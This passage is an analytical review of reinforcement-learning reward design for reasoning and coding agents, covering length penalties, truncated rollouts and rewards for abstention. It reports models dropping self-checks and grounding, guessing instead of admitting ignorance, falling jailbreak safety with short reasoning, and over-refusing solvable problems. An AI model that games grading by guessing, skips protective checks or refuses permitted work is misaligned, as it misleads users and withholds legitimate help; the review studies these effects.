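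### What length charges do to models

Peng and colleagues measured how the plain linear length penalty affects accuracy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model scored 81.2 percent before this training. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised its accuracy to 85.1 percent, with answers averaging 1,921 tokens. With the penalty, answers averaged 421 tokens and accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. A second model of the same size scored 87.2 percent without the penalty and 77.2 percent with it. On the much harder AIME 2025 problems, the losses were smaller, at 1.7 and 3.3 points.

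The paper emphasises the harm to hard problems, although the penalty lowers scores most on the easiest set in its results. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with their penalty on MATH500. However, some of the drop in the paper's scores may come from a difference in training methods. The runs with the penalty used GRPO, which enlarges small penalties when every attempt passes, while the runs without it used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

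A shorter answer doesn't prove that the model stopped checking itself, because token counts alone don't show which text disappeared, but there is reason to suspect it. Zhu and Li describe a measure called outcome efficiency, the share of an answer's tokens that the model has used when it first reaches the correct result. If a model reaches that result after 600 tokens and uses another 400 to confirm it, its efficiency is 60 percent. If it stops at once, its efficiency is 100 percent. Training towards this measure discourages confirmation, because checking a correct result lowers the score, and there is no way to know before checking whether the result is correct.

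*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a training run in which a length penalty led to a collapse in reasoning. The starting model scored 65.5 percent for the quality of its predicted searches and used a median of 52 tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on quality alone raised these figures to 73.2 percent and 62 tokens. A second run from the same starting model added a fixed length penalty that applied regardless of prediction quality. Early in that run, quality reached 72.8 percent with a median of only 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of outputs with any visible reasoning fell from 72 percent to 0.2 percent. Quality ended at 64.8 percent, and 10.5 percent of predictions were failures, such as unreadable or unsupported predictions, compared with 3.6 percent in the run without the penalty.

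The outputs still read well, scoring 0.81 for wording on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than in the run without a length penalty. But their score for grounding in what the shopper had done fell from 0.76 to 0.39. A developer who measured only fluency, or stopped measuring at the promising early stage, would have missed the problem. When the team penalized only good predictions, and only for reasoning above a budget, quality recovered to 74.0 percent with a median of 42 tokens.

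Shopping searches are very different from code. Many different searches can be right, another language model supplied part of the quality score, and the task included nothing that had to be protected. The length penalty was also cruder than the linear one above, because it applied to bad predictions too. The order of events still carries over to code, with length falling first and grounding being lost later.

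Balaji and colleagues trained versions of L1 to answer harmful requests safely at a requested length, then tested them on 60 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. An automated judge rated each answer as safe or unsafe. The models gave more safe answers when they had more tokens for reasoning. The only score the paper quotes for the shortest setting, 512 tokens, is 40 percent, or 24 of the 60 prompts.

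A plausible reason that short reasoning made refusals rarer is that recognising a disguised harmful request takes some thought, even though the refusal itself takes only a sentence. However, the experiment changed the reasoning length at the moment of answering and didn't compare models trained with and without a length penalty. It supports the claim that safe conduct can depend on having enough space to reason, at least in small models, but doesn't show whether a model trained to be brief would still reason longer when a request required it.

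The closest evidence on looking before acting comes from security testing. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model to obtain administrator rights on practice Linux machines, each with a planted weakness. Success earned +1 and failure −1. One variant added a bonus for finishing early, equal to 1 minus the fraction of the 20 permitted rounds the model used, so each extra round reduced a successful rollout's reward by 0.05. Another variant added a bonus of at most 0.1 for using less computing time.

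| Reward | Success on unseen machines after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| Success only | 83% |
| With the bonus for few rounds | 75% |
| With the bonus for little computing time | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 79% |

The round bonus lowered success by 8 points both times Normann and colleagues added it. They think it taught models a shortcut. Models trained with it often tried a familiar attack in the first round, before seeing any evidence that the machine had that weakness. This hurts success more on unseen machines than on familiar ones.

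Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so a single difference of 8 points could be chance, though two in the same direction make that less likely. At the best checkpoint of each training run, all four rewards scored between 87 and 90 percent. Not every penalty for effort did harm, since the bonus for computing time had the highest final score. But that bonus was also far smaller, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a bonus's size from the effect of what it measures.

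If their explanation is correct, the break-even condition has another weakness, because a check that isn't worth its extra length on training tasks may still be worth doing on new ones. Looking around first was a useful check, but the training reward could count only its value on the training machines, where a guess often worked.

### How much of the text was waste

Developers can object that most of the deleted text was useless, and there is good evidence that it was. With the length penalty that Ling and colleagues designed, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its answers on MATH500 from 4,141 tokens to 1,906, while accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.3 percent. On AIME 2024 it used about 30 percent fewer tokens and did no worse. The final version of the shopping system reasoned in a median of 14 tokens and reached the highest quality of any variant, 78.6 percent.

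On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's output fell from 1,629 tokens to 218, an 87 percent saving, while its accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 90.1. The drop in accuracy is minor for many uses, but it means about a third more wrong answers.

The reply is strong as far as tests can measure, but mathematics problems contain nothing that a model could damage. An experiment on them can show that deleting reasoning didn't affect the answers, but not that deleting it would leave a payroll script unaffected. The evidence that extra checking is wasteful therefore covers only checks that might have raised the score.

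In that domain, length penalties that adapt to difficulty undo much of the damage. Peng and colleagues multiply their relative penalty by the share of attempts that succeed, so if two attempts in eight are correct, the penalty applies at a quarter strength. With this penalty, their first model scored 85.0 percent on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens, practically the same accuracy as without a penalty, and 26.5 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 25.0.

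Ling and colleagues use length itself as a sign of difficulty. A correct answer earns

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}}$$

and the bonus flattens out as answers grow. With the values they use for illustration, $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, going from 300 to 600 tokens costs 0.068. Going from 7,000 to 10,000 costs only 0.008, although it adds ten times as much text. They also avoid dividing by the standard deviation, which would have restored the charge on long answers to full size.

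Both methods treat a task as easy if the model can pass it quickly and reliably. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much thought a correct answer needs, but it poorly predicts how much harm a careless answer could do. Changing one line in a helper function may be the easiest task in the training set. The length penalty would then apply to extra checking at full strength, even if the change is worth checking because a payroll script depends on that function.

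*FrogNano* does the opposite, for different reasons. Like *DAPO*, it discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, based on task results alone, so the length penalty applies only to tasks on which some attempts still fail. On tasks the model has mastered, it therefore isn't penalized for searching for other code that uses a function. A difficulty-aware penalty would be strongest on those tasks.

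Discarding those groups doesn't encourage the search; the reward has to give credit for care to do that. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a training set-up for agents that use tools, in which a judging model compares complete rollouts and awards up to 3 points for safety. The judge can rank safe use of a tool above unsafe progress, and an early refusal above a late one. The length penalty applies to each turn separately and starts only above 400 tokens. A single turn of 1,200 tokens would lose 2 points, while the same text spread over three turns of 400 would lose none. An agent can therefore make several short checks in separate turns before a risky command without a length penalty, and the judge can reward those checks if it identifies their purpose.

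## Token limits, turn limits and timeouts

A coding agent can avoid a per-turn length penalty by spreading its checks over several short turns, but every turn brings the rollout closer to a limit. Checking doesn't reduce the reward while the rollout stays within that limit, but a single check that pushes it over can lose the agent the whole reward. How much it loses depends on how the developer treats truncated rollouts, meaning those that a limit cuts off.

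### Why rollouts need limits

Some rollouts would never end on their own, because a model can keep rewriting and rerunning the same test. Long rollouts also take up a lot of memory. Before training its model on example rollouts, *SWE-Master* discarded those with more than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. These made up only about 5 percent of successful rollouts but were especially likely to exhaust memory. Rollouts can also take a long time to run. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair scientific software, and a single rollout may rebuild a Fortran program and run a full physics simulation. If the trainer waits for every rollout before each update, the slowest one holds up all the others.

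The mathematics runs in *DAPO* stop a response at 20,480 tokens. *SWE-Master* allows 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes per rollout. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training system for coding agents from the data company Snowflake, allows 100 turns, 131,072 tokens and 90 minutes. It also limits each response to 32,768 tokens and each command to 60 seconds.

Each kind of limit restricts a different kind of caution. Under a turn limit, a one-line command to look inside a folder uses as many turns as a long edit. Command output also fills the context window, the text a model can take in at once, so a search that lists hundreds of files uses it up quickly. Under a time limit, a slow test suite uses up time even if the model wrote only a few words to start it. With a 60-second limit per command, a test suite that needs two minutes cannot finish unless the model splits it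 up or runs it in the background.

Many rollouts hit these limits early in training, even though the limits seem generous. Most of the tasks solved in the example rollouts for *SWE-Master* took between 20 and 60 turns, but about 20 percent of rollouts early in its reinforcement learning ran out of turns or tokens. Geng and colleagues report two training runs in which 34 and 40 percent of rollouts hit a limit at first.

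### How to count a truncated rollout

The simplest rule is to give a truncated rollout a reward of 0, like any other failure, and a harsher one is to give it −1. Loss masking leaves the rollout's tokens out of the update, so the update doesn't directly make anything in the rollout more or less likely. The developer must then decide whether the masked rollout still counts as a 0 in the group average. The scaffold can also submit whatever patch exists when the limit is reached, so that the grader can give it full or partial credit.

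Suppose the model tries to fix the leap-year bug eight times. Four rollouts are quick, and two of them pass. In the other four, the model works carefully and reruns a slow test suite after every edit. All four would pass with enough time, but two time out. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

With no time limit, six of the eight rollouts pass and the mean is 0.75. Each careful rollout gets +0.25, for a total of +1. If timeouts score 0, the mean is 0.5. The two careful rollouts that pass get +0.5 each and the two that time out get −0.5 each, so their total is 0. If timeouts score −1, the mean is 0.25 and the total for the careful rollouts is −1.

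The table gives the summed advantages of the careful rollouts first, then those of the quick ones. In the right-hand column, all four quick rollouts also pass, so the extra care can't improve the grade. This column covers protective checks, such as the search that finds the payroll script. The last row assumes the patches were already correct when time ran out.

| Treatment of the two timeouts | Two of four quick rollouts pass | All four quick rollouts pass |
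|---|---|---|
| No limit, so no timeouts | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Scored 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 |
| Scored −1 | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.67 / −0.67 | 0 / 0 |
| Masked but counted as 0 in the average | +1 / 0 | +0.5 / +1 |
| Patch graded at half reward | +0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5 / +0.5 |

The model behaves the same way in every row that has a limit. In the middle column, the bookkeeping rule alone determines whether training encourages, ignores or discourages care.

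Counting masked rollouts as 0 seems to restore the careful total to +1, but it also raises the quick total from −1 to 0. The gap between the totals, which moves the model from one habit to the other, is then only half as large as with no limit. In the right-hand column, this rule reinforces both kinds of rollout, but the quick ones more, so the model still drifts towards quick rollouts. Leaving masked rollouts out of the average avoids that drift.

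The rules also differ in how often careful rollouts can time out before training favors quick ones. With the pass rates in the middle column and equal numbers of careful and quick rollouts, this happens when more than a quarter of careful rollouts time out if each timeout scores −1, or more than half if each scores 0. If timeouts are masked but still count as 0 in the average reward, the threshold is about 78 percent. If they are also left out of the average, no timeout rate makes training favor quick rollouts.

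### Punishing a rollout for running long

*DAPO* initially penalized truncated answers. The paper identifies this penalty as a source of noise, because it can punish sound reasoning merely for its length and so give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. When truncated answers were masked instead, training became more stable and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36.

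They later added a gradual penalty near the limit, which they call soft overlong punishment. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, with their settings, it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-\ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The length penalty is added to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, scores 0.5. The AIME 2024 score rose from 38 to 41 when this penalty was added to a setup that already used masking and one other change.

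Under this rule, a 1,000-token check carries no penalty if the answer still ends within 16,384 tokens. If the check falls entirely inside the penalty zone, it lowers the reward by 0.24, whether or not the answer is right. A right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so the check has to raise the probability of a right answer by more than 0.12 to increase the expected reward. That is a demanding requirement, but it applies only to long answers, and the penalty grows steadily instead of applying in full at a hard cutoff.

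Geng and colleagues observed the effects of training without masking in a coding environment. A rollout in their system can end because the repair is finished or because it has run out of turns or tokens. We can tell whether the repair works only if it was finished, but a reward based on outcomes alone treats both kinds of cutoff as failed repairs. Truncated rollouts also tend to be long, and the update averages over tokens, so the longest rollouts carry the most weight.

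In the unmasked run, the reward first rose and then fell below its starting point, while the number of tokens per turn dropped to less than a third. Because the turns were shorter, more rollouts reached the turn limit and were truncated, which led to more of the same penalty. A model penalized this way can therefore come to deliberate less at each step without getting any closer to finishing.

To fix this, they masked truncated rollouts but still counted their rewards in the group average. They also turned off the soft length penalty from *DAPO*, reasoning that length in their tasks reflects how hard a defect is to find and repair. With the mask, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on each of two scientific programs, one that simulates plasma and one that models ocean chemistry.

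| | Plasma program | Ocean program |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on held-out tasks | 0.357 → 0.857 | 0.286 → 0.571 |
| Truncated rollouts in training | 39.5% → 6.6% | 34.1% → 23.8% |
| Tokens per turn | 1,103 → 1,135 | 780 → 914 |

Truncation fell even though no truncated rollout received a negative update, and the turns did not get shorter. The zeros in the average help explain this because they lower the mean, which raises the advantage of every rollout that finishes, so training still favors finishing. The same mechanism produces the mild preference for quick rollouts in the example.

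These results are encouraging but narrow. The instructions specified the defective line and the kind of edit it needed, the held-out sets had only 14 and 21 tasks, and the comparison does not measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

### When masking goes wrong

The developers of DeepSWE, a coding agent from 2025, also recommended masking. According to *SWE-Master*, they gave truncated rollouts a reward of 0, left them out of the loss, and found that this made training more stable. *SWE-Master* tried the same strategy, but the reward declined steadily until training collapsed.

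Their own system at first gave truncated rollouts a score of 0 without masking them, which also went badly. Early in training, the model sometimes kept writing and changing tests without submitting a patch. When the researchers later graded the patches from truncated rollouts, 24.3 percent already solved the problem. About 20 percent of rollouts were truncated, so roughly 49 in every 1,000 rollouts had a correct patch but scored 0. The researchers think the model kept going because it lacked confidence and checked its work repeatedly, and because it wrote tests too strict for its own correct patch to pass.

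The extra checking in these rollouts was clearly excessive because it kept the model from submitting work that was already correct. But a reward of 0 penalizes the whole rollout, including the steps that found the correct fix. *SWE-Master* now submits the current patch automatically when a rollout exhausts its budget, and gives half the usual reward if the patch passes and still 0 if it fails.

With this rule, the reward rose steadily and rollouts grew longer. In later tests on SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with reinforcement learning often used 120 to 140 of its 150 turns, while the version before that training tended to submit earlier. The trained model also ran commands and edited code more often, and it solved 61.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 57.8 percent for the earlier version. The penalty for running out of budget therefore did not stop this model from testing its work.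 The penalty could still discourage a protective check, because a correct patch submitted in time receives twice the reward of the same patch submitted automatically when the budget runs out.

*SWE-Master* attributes its disagreement with DeepSWE to different starting points. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without a preparatory stage and used a simpler set of tasks, whereas *SWE-Master* first trained on long example rollouts from varied sources.

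Another possible explanation is that masking removes the pressure to stop. If every endless rollout is masked, a model that checks forever gets no direct correction. Liu and colleagues mention a warning from the cloud company Nebius that masking rollouts stuck in a loop can throw away useful negative feedback. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two training runs differed in more than masking. One run masked truncated rollouts, while the other graded their patches and gave half reward for success. The second run could have done better because it rewarded correct patches from truncated rollouts, which the first run masked.

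### Unfinished attempts and broken ones

Liu and colleagues make a distinction that a single rule for truncation misses. In their main training run, the reward depends on how the rollout ended:

| How the rollout ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model submitted a patch | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| It ran out of turns, total tokens, context or time | 0 |
| The limit cut off a single response partway through | −1 |
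| A command was malformed | −1 |
| The submission command was not exact | −1 |

They reason that a model which used up its turns made a real attempt and did not finish. Its score of 0 is already correct, and a further penalty would discourage exploration. But a malformed command gives no evidence about whether the model could fix the bug, and a score of 0 would rank it no lower than an honest failure.

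The −1 for breaking off also prevents a length penalty from making it better to give up early than to try and fail. Suppose the length penalty is proportional to the turns used and reaches 0.1 at the full 100 turns. Without the −1, an honest attempt that fails at the end would score −0.1, while one that breaks off after two turns would score −0.002.

These rules penalise some cautious behaviour. A model that reasons for more than 32,768 tokens before a risky command gets −1, though the same reasoning spread over two turns would be acceptable. The format rules also forbid visible text between the model's private reasoning and its command, so a model that writes a one-sentence warning before deleting a folder would end its rollout with the lowest possible score.

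An earlier version was stricter about repeated checks. It ended a rollout with a reward of 0 when the model ran the same command a third time without a successful edit in between, which would include rerunning tests on unchanged code. Liu and colleagues switched this rule off for the main run.

They did not compare training with and without the −1 rule, but they did compare length penalties in a version of the system where every budget exhaustion scored 0. Without a length penalty, the model solved an average of 51.9 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified over ten checkpoints. Penalizing turns and input tokens lowered the average to 45.4 percent, and also penalizing output tokens lowered it to 42.6 percent. The penalties raised the early peak to 60.0 percent at update 250, but the score had fallen to 20.3 percent by update 350. In this system, a hard limit with a score of 0 was enough to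 keep rollouts finite, and adding a length penalty made training less stable.

The limits can also change which tasks remain in training. In the same version, the system retires a task after all eight rollouts fail on three consecutive appearances. A task that needs more than 100 turns would always fail, so the system would soon retire it, and the model would lose the chance to learn to work through it carefully.

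### Slow rollouts in asynchronous training

Many systems now avoid waiting for the slowest rollout by training asynchronously, with some processors generating rollouts while others update the model. A long rollout may begin under one version of the model and end several versions later. Training on outdated rollouts can be unstable, so Liu and colleagues set a maximum age, measured in updates, and drop any group that exceeds it.

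A maximum rollout age, measured in updates, can create a second time limit that nobody set deliberately. In one run, an update took 11.6 minutes and the maximum age was four updates. A rollout that spans more than four updates has lasted at least 46 minutes, about half the official 90-minute limit. At the same speed, a maximum age of eight updates would correspond to 93 minutes, so the official limit would apply first.

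If one rollout takes so long that its group becomes too old, the system drops the whole group. This can remove the comparison in which care would have been rewarded, though it doesn't give careful rollouts a negative advantage. If 5 percent of rollouts were too slow, independently of one another, the system would drop about a third of all groups of eight. Groups in which a rollout ran a slow test suite would be most at risk, because the time spent on tests counts even though the model is writing nothing.

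At one point the system dropped 27 rollouts per update while using 128 for training. The main cause was poor scheduling, which left one processor with 186 requests at once while others had 8. Better scheduling reduced the loss to 0.8 rollouts per update. In other runs, raising the maximum rollout age from four to eight updates cut the share of dropped rollouts from 1.8 to 0.1 percent, with no clear effect on accuracy.

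These figures don't measure how careful the dropped rollouts were, so they show how asynchronous training could favour quick work, but not that it did. Delaying slow rollouts is less of a concern than dropping them. If the trainer takes groups as they finish, quick ones dominate the first few batches, but slow ones are still used later. Geng and colleagues also train asynchronously, and they adjust the weight of tokens from an outdated version of the model to correct for its age.

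### Limits the model knows about

A model needs information about a limit to plan around it. After every turn, *SWE-Master* gives the model its current step number, the maximum number of steps and the number remaining. Without this information, a model can learn from rewards that long rollouts tend to fail, but it has trouble predicting whether one more check would exceed the limit.

Whether the model can see the limit can determine whether training favours checking. Suppose, as before, that an extra test run raises the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.75. In 10 percent of rollouts, however, too few turns remain for the test run, and attempting it causes a timeout and a reward of 0. A model that can't see the limit and always checks earns 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 on average, less than the 0.70 it would earn by never checking. A model that can see the limit checks when there is room and otherwise submits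 at once, earning 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.745 on average.

The payroll search never improves the grade. A model that always searches without knowing the limit earns 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. With the countdown, it can search whenever there is room and still earn 0.70. Searching then has no effect on reward in nine rollouts out of ten, and the model skips it only in the tenth.

The trained model in *SWE-Master* uses many turns, which fits this account, since a model that can see 30 turns remaining has less reason to hurry. But the paper's main comparison of training runs is about how truncated rollouts are handled, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the countdown. The countdown also covers only turns, so a model with 60 turns left can still start a long test suite and hit the 90-minute limit without warning.

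## Saying that a mathematics problem cannot be answered

A model that replies "I don't know" to a mathematics problem earns no credit, because the reply never matches the stored answer, whereas a coding agent that runs out of turns may still earn half the reward for its patch. Yet "I don't know" is sometimes the best reply, either because the problem is too hard for the model or because it has no answer, as when a number is missing or two conditions contradict each other.

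### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

With right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0.

Suppose four of eight rollouts abstain and four guess, and one guess is right. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each, so the update discourages the four abstentions as much as the three wrong answers. If each guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, at least one succeeds in nearly one group in five. In the remaining groups, every rollout scores 0 and there is no update, so the abstention rate does not recover.

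A length penalty that also applies to failures slightly favours abstention, since "I don't know" takes few tokens. At 0.00002 per token, the penalty for a 3,000-token attempt is 0.06, so if a correct answer earns 1, attempting the problem raises expected reward only when the chance of success is above 6 percent. But ordinary training sets contain only problems with a stored answer, so the model is never trained on a problem where abstaining would be right.

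### What a wrong answer has to cost

A designer can make guessing less attractive by subtracting $\lambda$ for a wrong answer and leaving abstention at 0. Answering then pays if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with $\lambda = 9$, when it is more than 90 percent likely. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this cutoff Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper on recognition errors. *TIAR* (2026) applies the same calculation to TruthRL, an earlier training method whose rewards of +1, 0 and −1 give a threshold of 50 percent.

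The alternative is to leave wrong answers at 0 and give a fixed reward $a$ for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if $p > a$. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses such a reward and lets the model abstain partway through its reasoning rather than finish a hopeless attempt.

These two designs are equivalent under GRPO. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards of the penalty design and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for abstaining. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so neither step has any effect. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers therefore produces the same updates as a reward of 0.75 for abstaining.

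Dividing by the standard deviation can also override the threshold. Suppose $\lambda = 9$ and seven of eight rollouts abstain. The eighth has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 9. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, GRPO encourages answering whenever $p$ is above 0.5, whatever the penalty. On a problem with $p = 0.7$, answering loses 2 points on average under the stated rule, yet the update still favours it. Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division.

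### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary training removes abstention. Song, Shi and Zhao started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. For example, one original problem asks for the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15. The altered version states that the hands form an angle and asks for "the previous angle". o3-mini could leave a problem unchanged if no alteration would be plausible.

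Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged about 87 percent of o3-mini's rewrites to be properly unanswerable. Their agreement was only moderate, which indicates how hard it can be to tell whether an olympiad problem has a solution. The test set contained 246 altered problems that people had verified.

They trained four models: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer, so no model had to come up with that option on its own.

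Ordinary training, which included no unanswerable problems, lowered refusal rates for every model on all three test sets of unanswerable problems. On one set of word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen model refused 30 percent before training and 8 percent after. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and about 20 percent, and most ended near zero.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused after ordinary training and after training on this mix.

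| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |

The smallest model learned almost nothing about flawed mathematics problems when they made up 10 percent of its training data. Its average refusal rate rose to about 90 percent when they made up 30 percent.

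Accuracy on solvable problems was mostly preserved. On MATH-500, it was unchanged for the three Qwen models and fell from 43 to 40 percent for Llama. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Qwen model fell from 90 to 85 percent. The largest losses came on AMC23, a set of competition problems. In the order of the table, the four models went from 55 to 47, 57 to 50, 57 to 47 and 15 to 12 percent. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so each model lost between one and four problems. The smallest model lost the most on AMC23 while refusing almost no flawed problems, so excessive refusal is unlikely to explain its whole drop.

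The factual questions came from SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located. None of the models had trained on unanswerable factual questions, and Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but the study did not test the models on answerable factual questions, so a model that refused everything outside mathematics would have scored 100 percent. The result does show that models trained to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems also refuse very different kinds of questions.

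### Abstention in larger models

In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the complaint to larger models and argue that some reported gains in accuracy come from models attempting more questions. In a hypothetical example, one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 48 right. The second model has the better score, but it gives 52 wrong answers compared with the first model's 20.

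DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unattempted, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate, at 34.6 percent against 27.5, and its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. R1's higher rate of answering was therefore partly justified, though Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the questions only it attempted as modest.

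Their figures also complicate the case against reinforcement learning, because imitation alone was enough to remove nearly all abstentions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for a version trained only to imitate R1's reasoning and 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation may have had this effect because the examples came from a model that seldom abstained.

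The paper acknowledges that verifiable rewards work in mathematics and code. It recommends that developers report refusal rates, accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and how well confidence matches accuracy. It also recommends comparing models with equal numbers of attempts and checking whether test problems leaked into the training data. These measurements would reveal if training had made a model abstain less often, but reporting them would not prevent that.

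### When refusing pays

Song and colleagues trained on a mix of solvable and unanswerable problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or a refusal on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else, including a refusal on a solvable problem.

Let $q$ be the model's probability that a problem is unanswerable, and $p$ its chance of solving the problem if it is not. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so refusing pays if

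$$q > (1-q)p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the model should refuse when $q$ is above 0.375. If 10 percent of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing everything earns 0.10 and answering everything earns 0.54. Refusing helps only if the model can recognise unanswerable problems well enough to raise $q$ from 0.10 to above 0.375 on some of them.

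When half the problems are unsolvable, the calculation reverses. Refusing everything earns 0.50 and answering everything earns 0.30, so a model that cannot tell which problems are unsolvable does best by never answering. The models in the study did not refuse everything, but their average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama.

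Even if only 10 percent of the problems are flawed, training can reward the model for refusing problems that are merely hard. If $p = 0.1$, the threshold falls to 0.09, so the model gains by refusing without any sign that the problem is flawed. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants "I don't know" to mean. For a person relying on the answer, a refusal may be better than an attempt that fails nine times in ten.

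### Naming what is missing

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, separate flawed problems from hard ones by rewarding a model for identifying what is missing. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of the gap adds 0.7, so a refusal can earn 1 in total. A second language model compares the explanation with a reference. On a solvable problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. (A separate reward for correct formatting can be left aside here.)

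The table shows how high $q$ must be under each rule before refusing has a higher expected reward than answering, for a moderately difficult problem and a hard one. Under the rule with a penalty of 1, any answer to an unanswerable problem is assumed to count as wrong.

| Rule | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a flawed problem earns 1 | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| A wrong answer costs 1, refusing earns 0 | 0.17 | any $q$ |
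| *Abstain-R1*, if the model always names the gap | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| *Abstain-R1*, if it never does | 0.84 | 0.79 |

*Abstain-R1* makes refusal much harder to justify, especially for a model that can't identify what is wrong with the problem. But when a model can't solve a solvable problem, it scores 0 for making up an answer and −1, the lowest possible score, for honestly replying that it doesn't know. The design therefore encourages reporting flaws and discourages admitting ignorance, even though both replies put the same words in the answer box.

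Zhai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first on written examples and then with these rewards, on a mixture in which about 30 percent of problems were unanswerable. On their own test, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4 to 68.1 percent, and the model both refused and correctly named the gap on 55.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, managed 52.2 and 46.5 percent. (DeepSeek-V3 refused 58.4 percent, so the two DeepSeek models differ much less here than on the factual questions in the position paper.)

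Models learned to name what a question was missing mostly from the written examples. A model trained on those alone did so on 37.0 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 8.5 percent for one trained by reinforcement learning without them. The extra reward of 0.7 helped modestly, since removing it from the full method lowered the figure from 55.1 to 50.2 percent.

The −1 penalty for refusing a solvable problem mattered more. Without it, the model refused 36.2 percent of the answerable questions and answered 46.1 percent correctly. With it, the model refused 20.4 percent and answered 57.2 percent correctly. That false refusal rate is still high, though the starting model's was almost the same, at 18.8 percent. The same training without unanswerable problems reduced false refusals to 0.5 percent and raised accuracy to 67.5 percent, but that model refused only 4.4 percent of unanswerable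 questions. By that comparison, learning to refuse lowered accuracy by about ten points.

A program, rather than a second model, can sometimes check the claim that a question has no positive answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a model small logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The model could prove that the conclusion follows, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does, and a program checked that the list was complete. When only a valid proof or list earned reward, the model stayed at least 90 percent honest about conclusions that do not follow.

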